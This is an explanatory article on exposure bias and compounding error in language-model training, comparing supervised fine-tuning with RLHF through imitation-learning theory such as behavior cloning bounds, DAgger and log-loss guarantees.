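# Compounding error, exposure bias and the case for reinforcement learning over imitation in language models

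## What is the argument that reinforcement learning should beat imitation?

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. During training it predicts each token from text that a person wrote, but in use it predicts from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias. Many researchers hold that it makes each mistake increase the chance of another, so that total error grows faster than the length of the output, an effect known as compounding error. Some of them use this effect to explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces better assistants than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT only trains a model to reproduce example answers, while RLHF trains it on its own outputs, using a learned score to reward the good ones.

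The argument predates language models and comes from work on teaching machines by demonstration. Suppose an engineer trains a self-driving car on recordings of a careful driver. The driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain almost nothing about how to steer back from the edge of the road. A small steering error takes the car to a place the recordings do not cover, where it is likely to make a larger error.

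### Writing as a sequence of decisions

To extend this worry from driving to text, we have to describe writing as a series of decisions. The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the next state, a reward, and a distribution of starting states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) matches these parts to text generation. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. The action is the next token, the transition appends that token to the prefix, and the policy is the language model. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps, which here is the number of tokens in the output.

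Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, give a small example. The starting state is "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", which makes the state "The color of the sky is", then picks "blue" and stops. The current state and the chosen word fully determine the next state, whereas the same push from a robot can leave a cup in different places.

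For a prompt x and an output of tokens y₁ to y_H, the probability of the whole output under a policy π is a product of single decisions:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

A language model predicts each token from all the tokens before it, so a different choice early on changes the prefixes it predicts from later.

Text generation is an unusual decision process in other ways too. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that the Llama models choose among about 32,000 tokens at each step, compared with roughly ten actions in an Atari game, and that almost any text can serve as a starting state. Text generation also lacks a built-in reward, because no rule determines whether a reply was helpful in the way the rules of Go determine who won. Developers can train a model to imitate helpful replies written by people (SFT), or learn a reward from people's judgments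 and train the model against it (RLHF).

### Why supervised fine-tuning is behavior cloning

Behavior cloning is the simplest form of imitation. An engineer records the states an expert encountered and the actions the expert took, then fits a policy π by maximizing the average log-probability of those actions, log π(action | state). The learner takes no actions of its own during training. In SFT, a developer collects prompts with example responses and maximizes the average of log π(token | prefix) over the tokens of those responses. This is the same objective, with the prefix as the state and the token as the action. Sun and van der Schaar extend the point to pretraining, the earlier and much larger stage in which a model learns to predict text from a general corpus.

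Such training supplies the prefixes through teacher forcing. The model predicts a token, the loss measures how much probability it gave to the true one, and training then continues from the true token, whatever the model would have chosen. Suppose an example response begins "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which", but the model would have written "Sydney". The loss penalizes the model at that token, and the model then practices continuing a sentence about Canberra. It gets no practice at continuing or retracting a sentence in which it has just named Sydney. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, call this a "comfort zone" and argue that a model trained only in this way never learns to recover from failure.

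Exposure bias and compounding error are separate claims. Exposure bias, strictly, means that a model is trained on prefixes from the expert's text but has to continue its own prefixes in use. This is true of every model trained by teacher forcing, unless it copies the expert perfectly and so produces the same prefixes with the same frequencies. Compounding error means that the model does worse on its own prefixes, and by enough that errors build up. A model could have exposure bias without compounding error if it constantly met unfamiliar prefixes but still continued them sensibly, for instance because its pretraining corpus was full of human slips and corrections.

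### From captions and translation to human feedback

*Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) makes both claims and still keeps them distinct. It first describes the discrepancy between training and use. It then identifies the main problem as early mistakes, which become part of the model's input and can grow quickly because the model may not have seen anything like the resulting prefixes in training. The proposed remedy, scheduled sampling, sometimes feeds the model its own guess instead of the true token during training.

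Later the same year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) introduced the term "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* for the case in which a model is exposed only to the training data and never to its own predictions. In the sentence just before the definition, they assert that errors "will quickly accumulate". Later authors often conflate exposure bias with this supposed effect, perhaps because the two were introduced together. Ranzato and colleagues credit the underlying idea to Daumé and colleagues, who in 2009 proposed letting a model use its own predictions in training, and to Ross and colleagues, who developed a similar idea for imitation learning in 2011.

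"Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks" used reinforcement learning to address exposure bias. The network wrote a whole sentence and received a reward at the end, and an algorithm called REINFORCE raised the probability of word choices that had led to high rewards. The reward was BLEU or ROUGE, two scores that count the overlap in word sequences between an output and a reference text. With a vocabulary of around 10,000 words and sentences of 10 to 30 words, a network that started from random choices would hardly ever find a good sentence. Training therefore started with a network that had already learned by imitation, and the network gradually wrote more of each sentence itself. The method beat the baselines, including ordinary teacher forcing, on summarization, translation and image captioning.

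However, Ranzato and colleagues were trying to fix two problems with standard training in that experiment. The prefixes came from the wrong source, and the loss was computed on single words while the evaluation used whole sentences. Because their method addressed both at once, we can't determine from its advantage over teacher forcing how much of the harm came from exposure bias. The same difficulty arises with RLHF.

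*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a project at OpenAI, makes the step to human feedback explicit. It gives several reasons why training on human-written summaries does not yield the best summaries. The usual loss treats an invented fact much like a harmless synonym. It also rewards the model for copying poor demonstrations along with good ones. The remaining reason, which gets only half a sentence, is "distributional shift during sampling", another name for exposure bias.

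Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions and produced InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. This is SFT, on about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a network that gives any response a score.
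3. The fine-tuned model wrote new responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the language model to score higher.

The formulas are short. If people preferred response y₊ to response y₋ for prompt x, the loss for the reward model r in Stiennon and colleagues' version is −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. The loss is small when the preferred response scores much higher. In the reinforcement learning step the language model then maximizes

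r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x)]

where π_RL is the model in training, π_SFT is the fine-tuned model that it started from, and β sets the strength of the second term. That term penalizes drift away from the starting point, partly because the reward model's scores mean little for text unlike anything it saw in its own training. The score covers the whole response and arrives only at the end.

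In the summarization study, readers preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the original human summary 61 percent of the time. They preferred the output of a supervised model ten times as large to the human summary 43 percent of the time. People also preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the supervised baseline in about 73 percent of comparisons. These models are now old, but their results raised the question of why RLHF worked.

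### Sun's argument

The most direct answer along these lines comes from Sun (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs*. Its premises and conclusion run as follows:

1. SFT is behavior cloning.
2. Behavior cloning suffers from compounding error. In the worst case the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the length, while a learner that trains in the states it reaches itself, with an expert to correct it there, can hold the growth to a straight line.
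3. RLHF trains the model on its own outputs, which it can do because the transition rule is known.
4. So RLHF beats SFT.

Sun defends the third premise by arguing that only the human judgments in RLHF are fixed. Developers collect a set of comparisons before training because people are too slow and expensive to judge every response during it. The model can still generate new responses during training, since the next state is always the old prefix with a token added, and the reward model can score them in place of people. On this account, RLHF need not have the mismatch that behavior cloning has from learning on a fixed record. A robotics team with a fixed set of recordings doesn't automatically have a way to simulate what happens next.

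Sun concludes that "as long as IL > BC, we have RLHF > SFT". IL here means only imitation learning in which the learner may act in the environment, and BC means behavior cloning, in which it may not. The conclusion relies on an analogy between IL and RLHF, but the two receive different feedback. As Sun notes, the guarantee that error grows only linearly assumes access to an expert who supplies the right action in each state the learner reaches. A reward model gives only one score for a finished response and doesn't identify the right token at any step. Sun lists this sparse feedback and credit assignment for individual tokens among the open problems of RLHF.

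A more guarded version of the argument separates two possible benefits of RLHF, reducing exposure bias and outperforming the demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations alone, then trains the policy against that reward on the policy's own outputs. This can reduce exposure bias, but the target is still the expert's behavior. RLHF instead learns from people's comparisons of responses, and a person can prefer a response that is better than any in the demonstrations, even one they could not have written. Whether RLHF outperforms the demonstrations depends on how accurate the reward model is and how much room for improvement the demonstrations leave. If the demonstrations are already excellent or the reward model is poor, much of the benefit of RLHF could come from reducing exposure bias.

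Better imitation does not obviously explain why the RLHF summarization model beat the human writers it had learned to imitate. A model that drew its summaries from exactly the same distribution as those writers would have no exposure bias, and it would win about half of its comparisons with them. The RLHF model won 61 percent. Some of that margin came from its longer summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues still found a clear preference for their larger model after correcting for length.

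In later work with van der Schaar, Sun restates the theorems on compounding error but gives other reasons why language models need reward models. Annotators find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to write a good one. In mathematics, training on worked solutions often fails to produce reasoning that carries over to new kinds of problem. A reward model can also filter answers after training.

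### The argument in 2026

The original argument still appears, mostly in work on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *PivotRL* (2026) argues that learning offline is not enough and the model must interact with its environment, because imitation error grows quadratically with the horizon. *GRAFT* (2026) applies the argument to tool use, where one wrong tool early in a plan can move the model off the intended path and later errors accumulate.

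Other researchers accept that exposure bias is the problem but propose solutions other than RLHF. Shen and colleagues want to keep SFT and give more weight to the tokens that matter, such as those that correct an error. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) proposes on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own outputs and a teacher model supplies target probabilities at every token. This needs no reward model. If exposure bias is the problem, the argument supports training on the model's own outputs, and RLHF is one of several ways to do that.

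Such training also has drawbacks. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) warns that a teacher's guidance can become unreliable on prefixes that the student wrote, because they may lie outside what the teacher handles well. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, add that outside examples can expose a model to behavior it would not yet reliably produce by itself. Sun's inequality does not account for this advantage of imitation.

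### Which premises are mathematical

Several parts of Sun's argument are true by definition or proof. SFT is behavior cloning, as comparing the two objectives shows. The next state is the old prefix plus a token because of how these models generate text, and RLHF trains on the model's own outputs because that is how the PPO step works. The quadratic bound is a theorem, so its relevance here depends on whether next-token training meets its assumptions.

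The remaining premises are empirical. A worst-case bound limits how large the error can get, but only measurement can show whether errors in real outputs grow faster than output length. The reward model must also be good enough to replace the expert on text that no human has judged. Even then, RLHF beats SFT only if the reduction in compounded error outweighs whatever the model loses by learning from one imperfect score per response.

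## Why can small errors grow with the square of the length?

Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved the theorem behind Sun's second premise in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, where they trained programs to play a kart-racing game and Mario Bros. by imitating an expert. The theorem assumes that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. If a learner picks a different action from the expert with probability ε in the states the expert visits, then its expected total penalty over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H²ε.

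An engineer can estimate ε by testing a cloned policy on held-out recordings of the expert. For a language model, this estimate is the error rate under teacher forcing. It does not measure how the learner behaves in states that the expert never visits, which is why the bound contains a square.

### Deriving the bound

Assume that the expert always takes the same action in a given state. The learner's chance of error may differ from step to step along the expert's path. Since ε is the average of these chances over H steps, they add up to Hε. The rest of the argument takes four steps:

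1. Until its first mistake, the learner has taken the same actions as the expert, so it is still in states that the expert visits. The measured error rates apply there.
2. The chance that the learner has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the chances up to that step. It is therefore at most Hε.
3. After a mistake the learner may be in unfamiliar states, about which we have assumed nothing. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step.
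4. The expected extra cost at each step is therefore at most Hε. Over H steps this comes to H × Hε, or H²ε.

A longer task gives the learner more chances to make a mistake and leaves more steps afterward in which that mistake can cause further errors. Each effect contributes a factor of H, the length of the task, so the total error can grow with H².

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain the square with a learner that gets completely lost. It errs with probability ε at each step until its first mistake, then errs at every step that follows. The first mistake falls on step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1) and costs H−t+1 errors, counting itself. Adding up over all t gives

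expected errors = H − (1−ε) × [1 − (1−ε)^H] / ε

A learner that recovers immediately makes only Hε errors on average, because each mistake affects one step and doesn't change the chance of another. The table below compares the two learners for ε = 0.001, or one error in a thousand steps. The last column is the theorem's bound, capped at H because a learner can't make more than H errors in H steps.

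| Steps | Errors if the learner never recovers | Errors if it recovers at once | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 10 | 10,000 |

Lengthening the task from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies the lost learner's errors by about 75, close to the hundredfold increase that quadratic growth would give. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies them by only 24, because by then the learner is lost for most of the task and can't do much worse. Growth is quadratic only while Hε is well below 1. In that range the lost learner makes about H²ε/2 errors, which is half the bound.

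### The worst case as a fork in the road

The missing factor of two comes from spreading the mistakes evenly over the task. The learner's extra cost is larger when all the risk is at the first step, and Ross and Bagnell gave an example in which it reaches the full H²ε. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this example needs only three states.

For example, a drive of 100 steps might begin at a fork where the expert always turns left. The learner drives perfectly on the left-hand road, but in one run out of ten it turns right at the fork. Its error rate on the expert's route is 0.1 at the first step and zero at the other 99. This averages to 0.001, so a test on that route alone would show 99.9 percent accuracy. No recording shows the right-hand road, and in runs where it turns right, the learner receives the full penalty of 1 at each of the 100 steps.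 The expected total penalty over all runs is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is exactly H²ε with H = 100 and ε = 0.001.

A still earlier example is closer to text. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) credits it to Kääriäinen, who in 2006 studied a model that learns to predict the next item of a sequence from the previous correct item. This is teacher forcing, though the 2010 paper does not use that name. The formula in the paper matches a model that should repeat one symbol forever and copies its own last output, with a small chance ε of switching to a second symbol at each step. After a switch, it repeats the wrong symbol until it happens to switch back. At ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 errors in 100 steps and 284 in 1,000. Errors can therefore grow almost quadratically at first even when the model occasionally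 recovers by chance.

These examples prove that the bound is tight, so no one who knows only ε can replace H²ε with something smaller. They don't prove that behavior cloning will produce learners like the ones in them. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning performs perfectly on Ross and Bagnell's example after a single demonstration, because that demonstration includes the right turn at the fork.

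### How much one mistake costs

To get a better bound, we need to know what a mistake costs when someone competent takes over afterwards. Researchers call this the recoverability parameter, usually written μ. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and then following the expert to the end. Then μ is the largest value, over all states and actions, of

Q(s, expert's action) − Q(s, a)

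*Of Moments and Matching* (2021) roughly interprets such a constant, μ, as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. A driver who takes over a car near the edge of its lane can steer back within a few steps, so μ is small. If the car has already gone off a cliff, the driver can do nothing, and μ is close to H. In text, μ depends partly on how we score the result. A misspelled word barely lowers the score of an essay graded as a whole, but it can reduce a program's score to zero by stopping it from running.

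Ross and colleagues use this quantity to prove a second bound. If the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε in the states that *the learner* visits, its extra cost is at most μHε. The proof compares a series of hybrid drivers. The first follows the learner for the whole task, the second switches to the expert for the last step, the third for the last two steps, and so on until the expert does all the driving. Neighboring hybrids differ only in who chooses the action at one step. This matters only if the learner and expert disagree there, which happens with probability ε on average, and it then adds at most μ to the cost. Adding up the H changes gives μHε.

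If we count disagreements with the expert, a wrong action adds one to the loss and μ is at most 1. The bound is then Hε, the error count of the learner that recovers at once. With ε = 0.001, H = 1,000 and an expert who needs five steps to recover, the extra loss is at most 5. If a single early mistake can forfeit the entire reward, however, μ equals H and the bound returns to H²ε, even though the learner may make no more mistakes than before.

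### DAgger

The second bound requires a low error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, which behavior cloning doesn't provide. Ross and Bagnell had already proposed achieving this by training a separate policy for each step. The engineer trains a policy for step 1, lets it act, trains a policy for step 2 on the states that result, and continues to the end. A task of 1,000 steps would need 1,000 policies, trained in order.

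Ross and colleagues replaced this with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains a single policy for the whole task:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a policy to imitate the recordings.
2. Let the current policy perform the task, and save the states that it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action it would have taken in each of those states.
4. Add these states and answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole collection.
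5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best in validation.

In the driving example, the cloned car drifts toward the edge of the road. The driver labels those moments "steer left", and the next policy trains on them alongside the original recordings. In the simplest version, the driver only provides labels after the first round and doesn't steer, so the car gets into whatever trouble its own steering causes. Ross and colleagues also let the expert control some steps in early rounds, which can stop a poor first policy from filling the data with states that later policies will never see.

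Their guarantee for DAgger uses results from online learning, which studies learners that receive a new batch of data in every round. Here each batch consists of states that the latest policy reached. For certain losses, training on all the batches so far ensures that the policies' average loss, each measured on its own batch, approaches ε_N, the average loss over all N rounds of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. At least one policy in the series does no worse than the policies' average, and its loss is measured on states that it reached itself, so the second bound applies. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH, that policy's extra cost is at most μHε_N plus a constant.

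When μ is a small constant, this grows linearly with H. When μ equals H, it is quadratic again, as in behavior cloning. The 2023 paper *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* generalizes the definition of μ to other losses. Based on earlier work, it gives the same condition, that asking the expert during training saves many samples when μ is much smaller than H.

Behavior cloning's bound, H²ε, and DAgger's, μHε_N, are hard to compare directly because ε and ε_N measure error on different states. DAgger's ε_N covers every state that any policy in the series reached, including the strange ones from early rounds, and imitating the expert may be harder over this wider range. DAgger's proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, or another training method with the same online guarantee. A neural network's loss is not strongly convex in its weights,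 so the theorem only suggests what might work for neural networks.

### What happened in the games

Ross and colleagues trained a policy to steer in Super Tux Kart from a person's demonstrations, and counted how often the kart fell off a track that floats in space. Behavior cloning did not improve with more recordings, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of data per round, and after 15 rounds it had produced a policy that never fell off. A policy from one of Ross and Bagnell's earlier methods still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

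In the Mario experiment, the cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles because the expert had never shown it how to get free. The expert, a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, always jumped well before an obstacle and so was never pressed against one. Under DAgger, the expert also labeled the positions where Mario was stuck, and later policies learned to get out of them. Letting the expert control a share of the early steps helped slightly, raising the average distance traveled per stage from 2,980 to 3,030 units, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

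Both games were ideal for DAgger because the tasks were long, the expert could undo mistakes, and the cloning data lacked the relevant corrections. The gain was much smaller on handwriting recognition, the experiment most like text. The program read each word letter by letter, using its guess for the previous letter to help identify the next. It got 83.6 percent of letters right when trained with the correct previous letter, and 85.5 percent when trained with DAgger. The words averaged about eight letters, and each guess affected only a small part of the next input, so errors had little room to compound. All these policies were simple linear models, so the results are weak evidence of how large networks would behave.

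### What DAgger requires

DAgger's main requirement, as Sun acknowledged, is an expert who can answer questions about states the learner chose. The expert must also know what to do in situations they would never have entered. For text, a human writer would have to read every flawed, half-finished answer the model produced and repeatedly supply the next word. Versions for language models usually use a teacher model instead.

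The learner also has to act and make mistakes during training. This is harmless in a game, where the kart goes back to the middle of the track after a fall, but dangerous with a real car. In addition, the policy must be flexible enough to reproduce the expert's answers in all the states that come up. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) relaxes this last condition. Its method queries the expert along the learner's own path, and the model only needs to be able to represent the expert's value function, which is the reward to expect from each state onward. That function can be simpler than the expert's full policy. If so, being able to query the expert during training may help for reasons unrelated to length.

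### When no algorithm can beat the square

Ross and Bagnell's example leaves open whether a better algorithm could avoid quadratic growth. Rajaraman and colleagues answered this for tasks with a finite number of states, |S|, and a learner given N demonstrations. They showed that with a deterministic expert, behavior cloning loses at most on the order of |S|H²/N in reward relative to the expert. They also proved that every algorithm loses at least a constant multiple of this amount on some task. This holds even if the algorithm can act for N episodes and ask the expert what to do at every step, as DAgger does.

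In their hard task, the expert earns a point at every step, and its action leads to a new state drawn at random, usually the same common state but occasionally one of several rare ones. Any other action leads to a dead end that gives no points for the rest of the episode. Each rare state comes up at a given step with probability 1/(N+1), where N is the number of demonstrations, so more than a third of the time none of the demonstrations includes it at that step. A learner that lands in a rare state missing from the demonstrations has to guess.

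Suppose there are ten rare states, two possible actions and 1,000 demonstrations. The learner then guesses wrong at about 0.18 percent of steps. Over 100 steps it loses about 9 points, and over 200 steps about 33, nearly four times as many.

Asking the expert questions doesn't help, because the learner has nothing useful to ask about in the dead end. To see more of the task, it has to keep taking the expert's actions, and an episode in which it does so is equivalent to one more demonstration.

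The result depends on the assumption that the expert can choose a different action for the same state at each step. Seeing the right action in a state at step 3 therefore tells the learner nothing about the right action in that state at step 40. The bound covers tabular, time-varying policies, which are lookup tables with one entry for each combination of state and step. It doesn't rule out slower growth for policies that use the same rule at every step.

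The hard task also has the worst possible recoverability, since even the expert could not leave the dead end. A year later Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, in *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, called this task pathological and asked what changes if the expert can recover. For the same kind of lookup-table policy, they showed that a learner who can question the expert loses only about μ|S|H/N, while one that has only recordings can still lose on the order of |S|H²/N, even when μ is as small as 1. The expert could recover in that case, but the recordings contain no examples of this. The result is the clearest theoretical support for DAgger, but it applies only when the learner can question the expert and the expert can undo the learner's mistakes.

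Knowing the transition rule also helps. In 2020, Rajaraman and colleagues gave an algorithm for learners that know exactly how actions change the state and what the starting states are. It splits the demonstrations into two halves. In states where the first half shows what to do, it copies the expert. Elsewhere, it picks actions so that its simulated visits to states match those in the second half. If the expert is deterministic, the algorithm's loss grows at most as H to the power 1.5, without further queries to the expert. The transition rule for text is also known, but a bound that depends on the number of states is of little practical use for text because the number of possible prefixes is astronomical.

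An exception more relevant to language models arises when a policy shares parameters across steps. In the 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues studied experts that choose actions by a linear rule. If the rule can differ at every step, behavior cloning's loss can grow with H². If the same rule applies at every step, they give a learner whose loss grows only with H. Foster and colleagues make the same distinction for policies in general and associate the quadratic lower bound with policies that share no parameters between steps. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use the same weights at every position in the text. For policies that share parameters in this way, Foster and colleagues prove a bound for log-loss training that need not grow with the horizon at all.

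## Does the quadratic bound apply to next-token training?

The quadratic bound starts from one number, ε, the learner's average error rate per step in the expert's states. Next-token training minimizes log loss, and Foster and colleagues proved that this gives a stronger guarantee than a low ε does. Their first theorem covers a deterministic expert, one who always makes the same choice in the same state. It limits the regret, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. With probability at least 1 − δ, a learner trained on n demonstrations has a regret of at most

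8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the range of the total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies, or settings of the model's parameters, that training chooses among. The horizon H does not appear explicitly, but R or |Π| can depend on it.

Suppose an answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, so that R = 1. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.014. The learner's success rate is then at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, whether the answers are 100 tokens long or 100,000. The older analysis multiplies by H. For 1,000-token answers it gives about 1.7 even before constants, which is uninformative because two success rates can't differ by more than 1.

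### Log loss fits whole sequences

The log loss on one demonstration is the sum of −log π(token | prefix) over its tokens. The token probabilities multiply to give the probability of the whole response, so this sum equals −log π(y | x). Minimizing it over a dataset selects the policy that makes the complete responses most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation. Teacher forcing computes each response's probability one factor at a time. In robotics, the probability of a sequence also includes factors for how the environment responds, but these are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy minimizes the loss.

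Foster and colleagues measure how closely the learner matches the expert with the squared Hellinger distance. To compute it, we take every possible sequence, subtract the square root of its probability under one policy from the square root under the other, square the difference, and add up the results:

D² = Σ (√p(y) − √q(y))²

D² is 0 if the two policies produce the same sequences with the same frequencies, and 2 if they have no sequence in common. If the expert always gives one answer and the learner gives it 90 percent of the time, D² is about 0.103. When the expert is deterministic and the learner rarely differs from it, D² is roughly the learner's chance of writing anything else.

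Standard results on maximum likelihood then give D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, again without H. For example, if a candidate policy departs from the expert somewhere in one sequence out of a hundred, each demonstration has a 1 percent chance of revealing the difference, and the chance that 2,000 demonstrations all fail to reveal it is about two in a billion. With a million such candidates, the chance that any of them goes undetected is at most about 0.2 percent. These probabilities are the same whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand.

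### Counting sequences with any disagreement

So far the guarantee concerns sequences as wholes, but the classic worry is about the states that the learner reaches on its own. The proof deals with them in four steps:

1. Let one party write a sequence while the other picks, at each prefix, the token it would have written. Let ρ be the probability that they disagree at least once.
2. This probability is the same whichever party writes. Suppose the expert's answer has three tokens, to which the learner gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95. If the expert writes, the learner agrees throughout with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.684. If the learner writes, it produces exactly the expert's answer with the same probability, 0.684. Either way, ρ is 0.316.
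3. Where they never disagree, the learner earns what the expert earns. Otherwise it loses at most R. The regret is therefore at most Rρ.
4. For a deterministic expert, ρ is at most 4D². The regret is therefore at most 4R × D², and inserting the bound on D² gives the theorem.

The change of states stops mattering in the second step, because when we compute ρ we count a sequence as failed at the first disagreement and ignore whatever happens in the unfamiliar states after it.

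The proof therefore does not rely on the learner recovering from mistakes. A model could never recover after its first wrong token and still satisfy the bound, as long as few of its sequences contain a wrong token.

In the fork-in-the-road example, the chance of taking the wrong road, ρ, was 0.1 and R was 100, so Rρ gives the same loss of 10 as the quadratic bound, H²ε. In general, though, the same ε allows a whole-sequence failure rate anywhere from ε to Hε. Log-loss training uses more information than ε alone. After 100 demonstrations that all turn left, a policy that always turns left has a likelihood nearly 38,000 times that of the learner that turns right 10% of the time.

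### What has to hold

The theorem requires realizability, meaning that some setting of the parameters reproduces the expert exactly. There is no guarantee of this when the experts are human writers. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without realizability, log-loss training can again do worse as H grows. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) finds a separate exception for noisy demonstrations.

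The number of candidate policies must also not grow with length. With ten states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ possible lookup tables if the same table applies at every step, so log |Π| is about 7. If the table can differ at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidate policies, log |Π| is about 693, and the bound is roughly a hundred times larger. Transformers share their weights across positions, so a longer text does not automatically add parameters, but longer tasks can be harder and may need a more complex network.

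The count is also a problem when we apply the formula to real models. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has 2 to the power of 16 billion settings, and the logarithm of that is about 11 billion. The formula therefore gives no useful guarantee for the roughly 13,000 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised stage. Foster and colleagues show how to reduce the count by grouping similar policies, but how well neural networks generalize from limited data remains an open question. The inequality from the fourth step, regret ≤ 4R × D², avoids the problem because it holds for any learner, however it was trained.

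Finally, the total reward must stay within a fixed range. This condition suits outputs that receive one score at the end, as in RLHF or a test of whether an answer is correct. If each token can add a point, R equals H and the bound grows in proportion to length. The table shows how the regret bounds grow, leaving out constants and smaller terms. K is log |Π| when all steps share parameters. When they don't, k is the logarithm of the number of candidate rules at a single step.

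| Expert and policy | One score per output (R = 1) | Up to one point per token (R = H) |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | K/n | HK/n |
| Deterministic expert, separate rule at each step | Hk/n | H²k/n |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters | √(K/n) | H√(K/n) |

Under a bound of HK/n, doubling the length of the text doubles the maximum loss in reward, so the error does not compound. Before this result, only algorithms like DAgger were known to have such a guarantee for general policies.

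### Experts who vary

The last row matters most for text, because people do not always continue a sentence in the same way. Two writers who drew their words from identical distributions would still disagree constantly, so ρ is useless here. Foster and colleagues instead bound the difference in reward directly from the Hellinger distance. Up to constants, their result is

regret ≤ √(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(n) log(|Π|/δ)/n

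The quantity σ² measures how much the expert's reward depends on its own random choices. Each choice can change the expected reward, and σ² is the average squared change, summed over all H steps. This sum never exceeds the variance of the total reward. For an expert who passes a pass-or-fail test 90 percent of the time, it is therefore at most 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, whatever the value of H. If the expert is deterministic, σ² is zero and so is the first term.

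With a stochastic expert, one final score still gives a bound without H, but learning is slower. Halving the first term takes four times as many demonstrations, compared with about twice as many for a deterministic expert.

When every token can earn a point, the number of demonstrations, n, may have to grow with H² to keep the total loss below a fixed amount. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in general. For a fixed n, however, the loss still grows only in proportion to H. If no single choice can change the expected reward by more than a constant, n also needs to grow only linearly with H.

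### Imperfect training

The theorem applies to the policy with the lowest possible training loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) objects that exact minimization is impossible for model classes such as neural networks, and says that no study is known of how the leftover error affects performance. Foster and colleagues do address this effect in an appendix. If training stops with a loss per demonstration ε_opt above the minimum, the regret bound increases by a constant times R × ε_opt.

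They describe this as independent of the horizon, but ε_opt sums the excess loss over every token in a demonstration. An excess of 0.0001 per token comes to 0.01 over 100 tokens and to 1 over 10,000, where the bound is worthless. The bound is independent of length only if the excess for the whole sequence stays fixed, which requires a smaller excess per token as sequences get longer.

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how training affects coverage in a simplified language model with fixed features. A model has good coverage when it rarely gives a response from the data far less probability than the data source does. For one pass of ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the paper's coverage guarantee worsens with response length, and rescaling the gradients removes this dependence.

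Chen and colleagues also show that the KL divergence between the data and the learned model can grow in proportion to H, even in a realizable problem with a single parameter. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, and it has no upper limit, so a few sequences that the model gets badly wrong can dominate it. The squared Hellinger distance can't exceed 2, so the same failures add little to it if they are rare. In an experiment on graph reasoning, the KL divergence of trained models rose linearly with length while their coverage did not change. A growing whole-sequence log loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that rewards are getting worse.

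### Why querying the expert gives no general advantage

The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues is consistent with this theorem. Their policies use a separate lookup table for each step, so log |Π| grows with H. Foster and colleagues' bound is therefore also quadratic when each step can earn a point.

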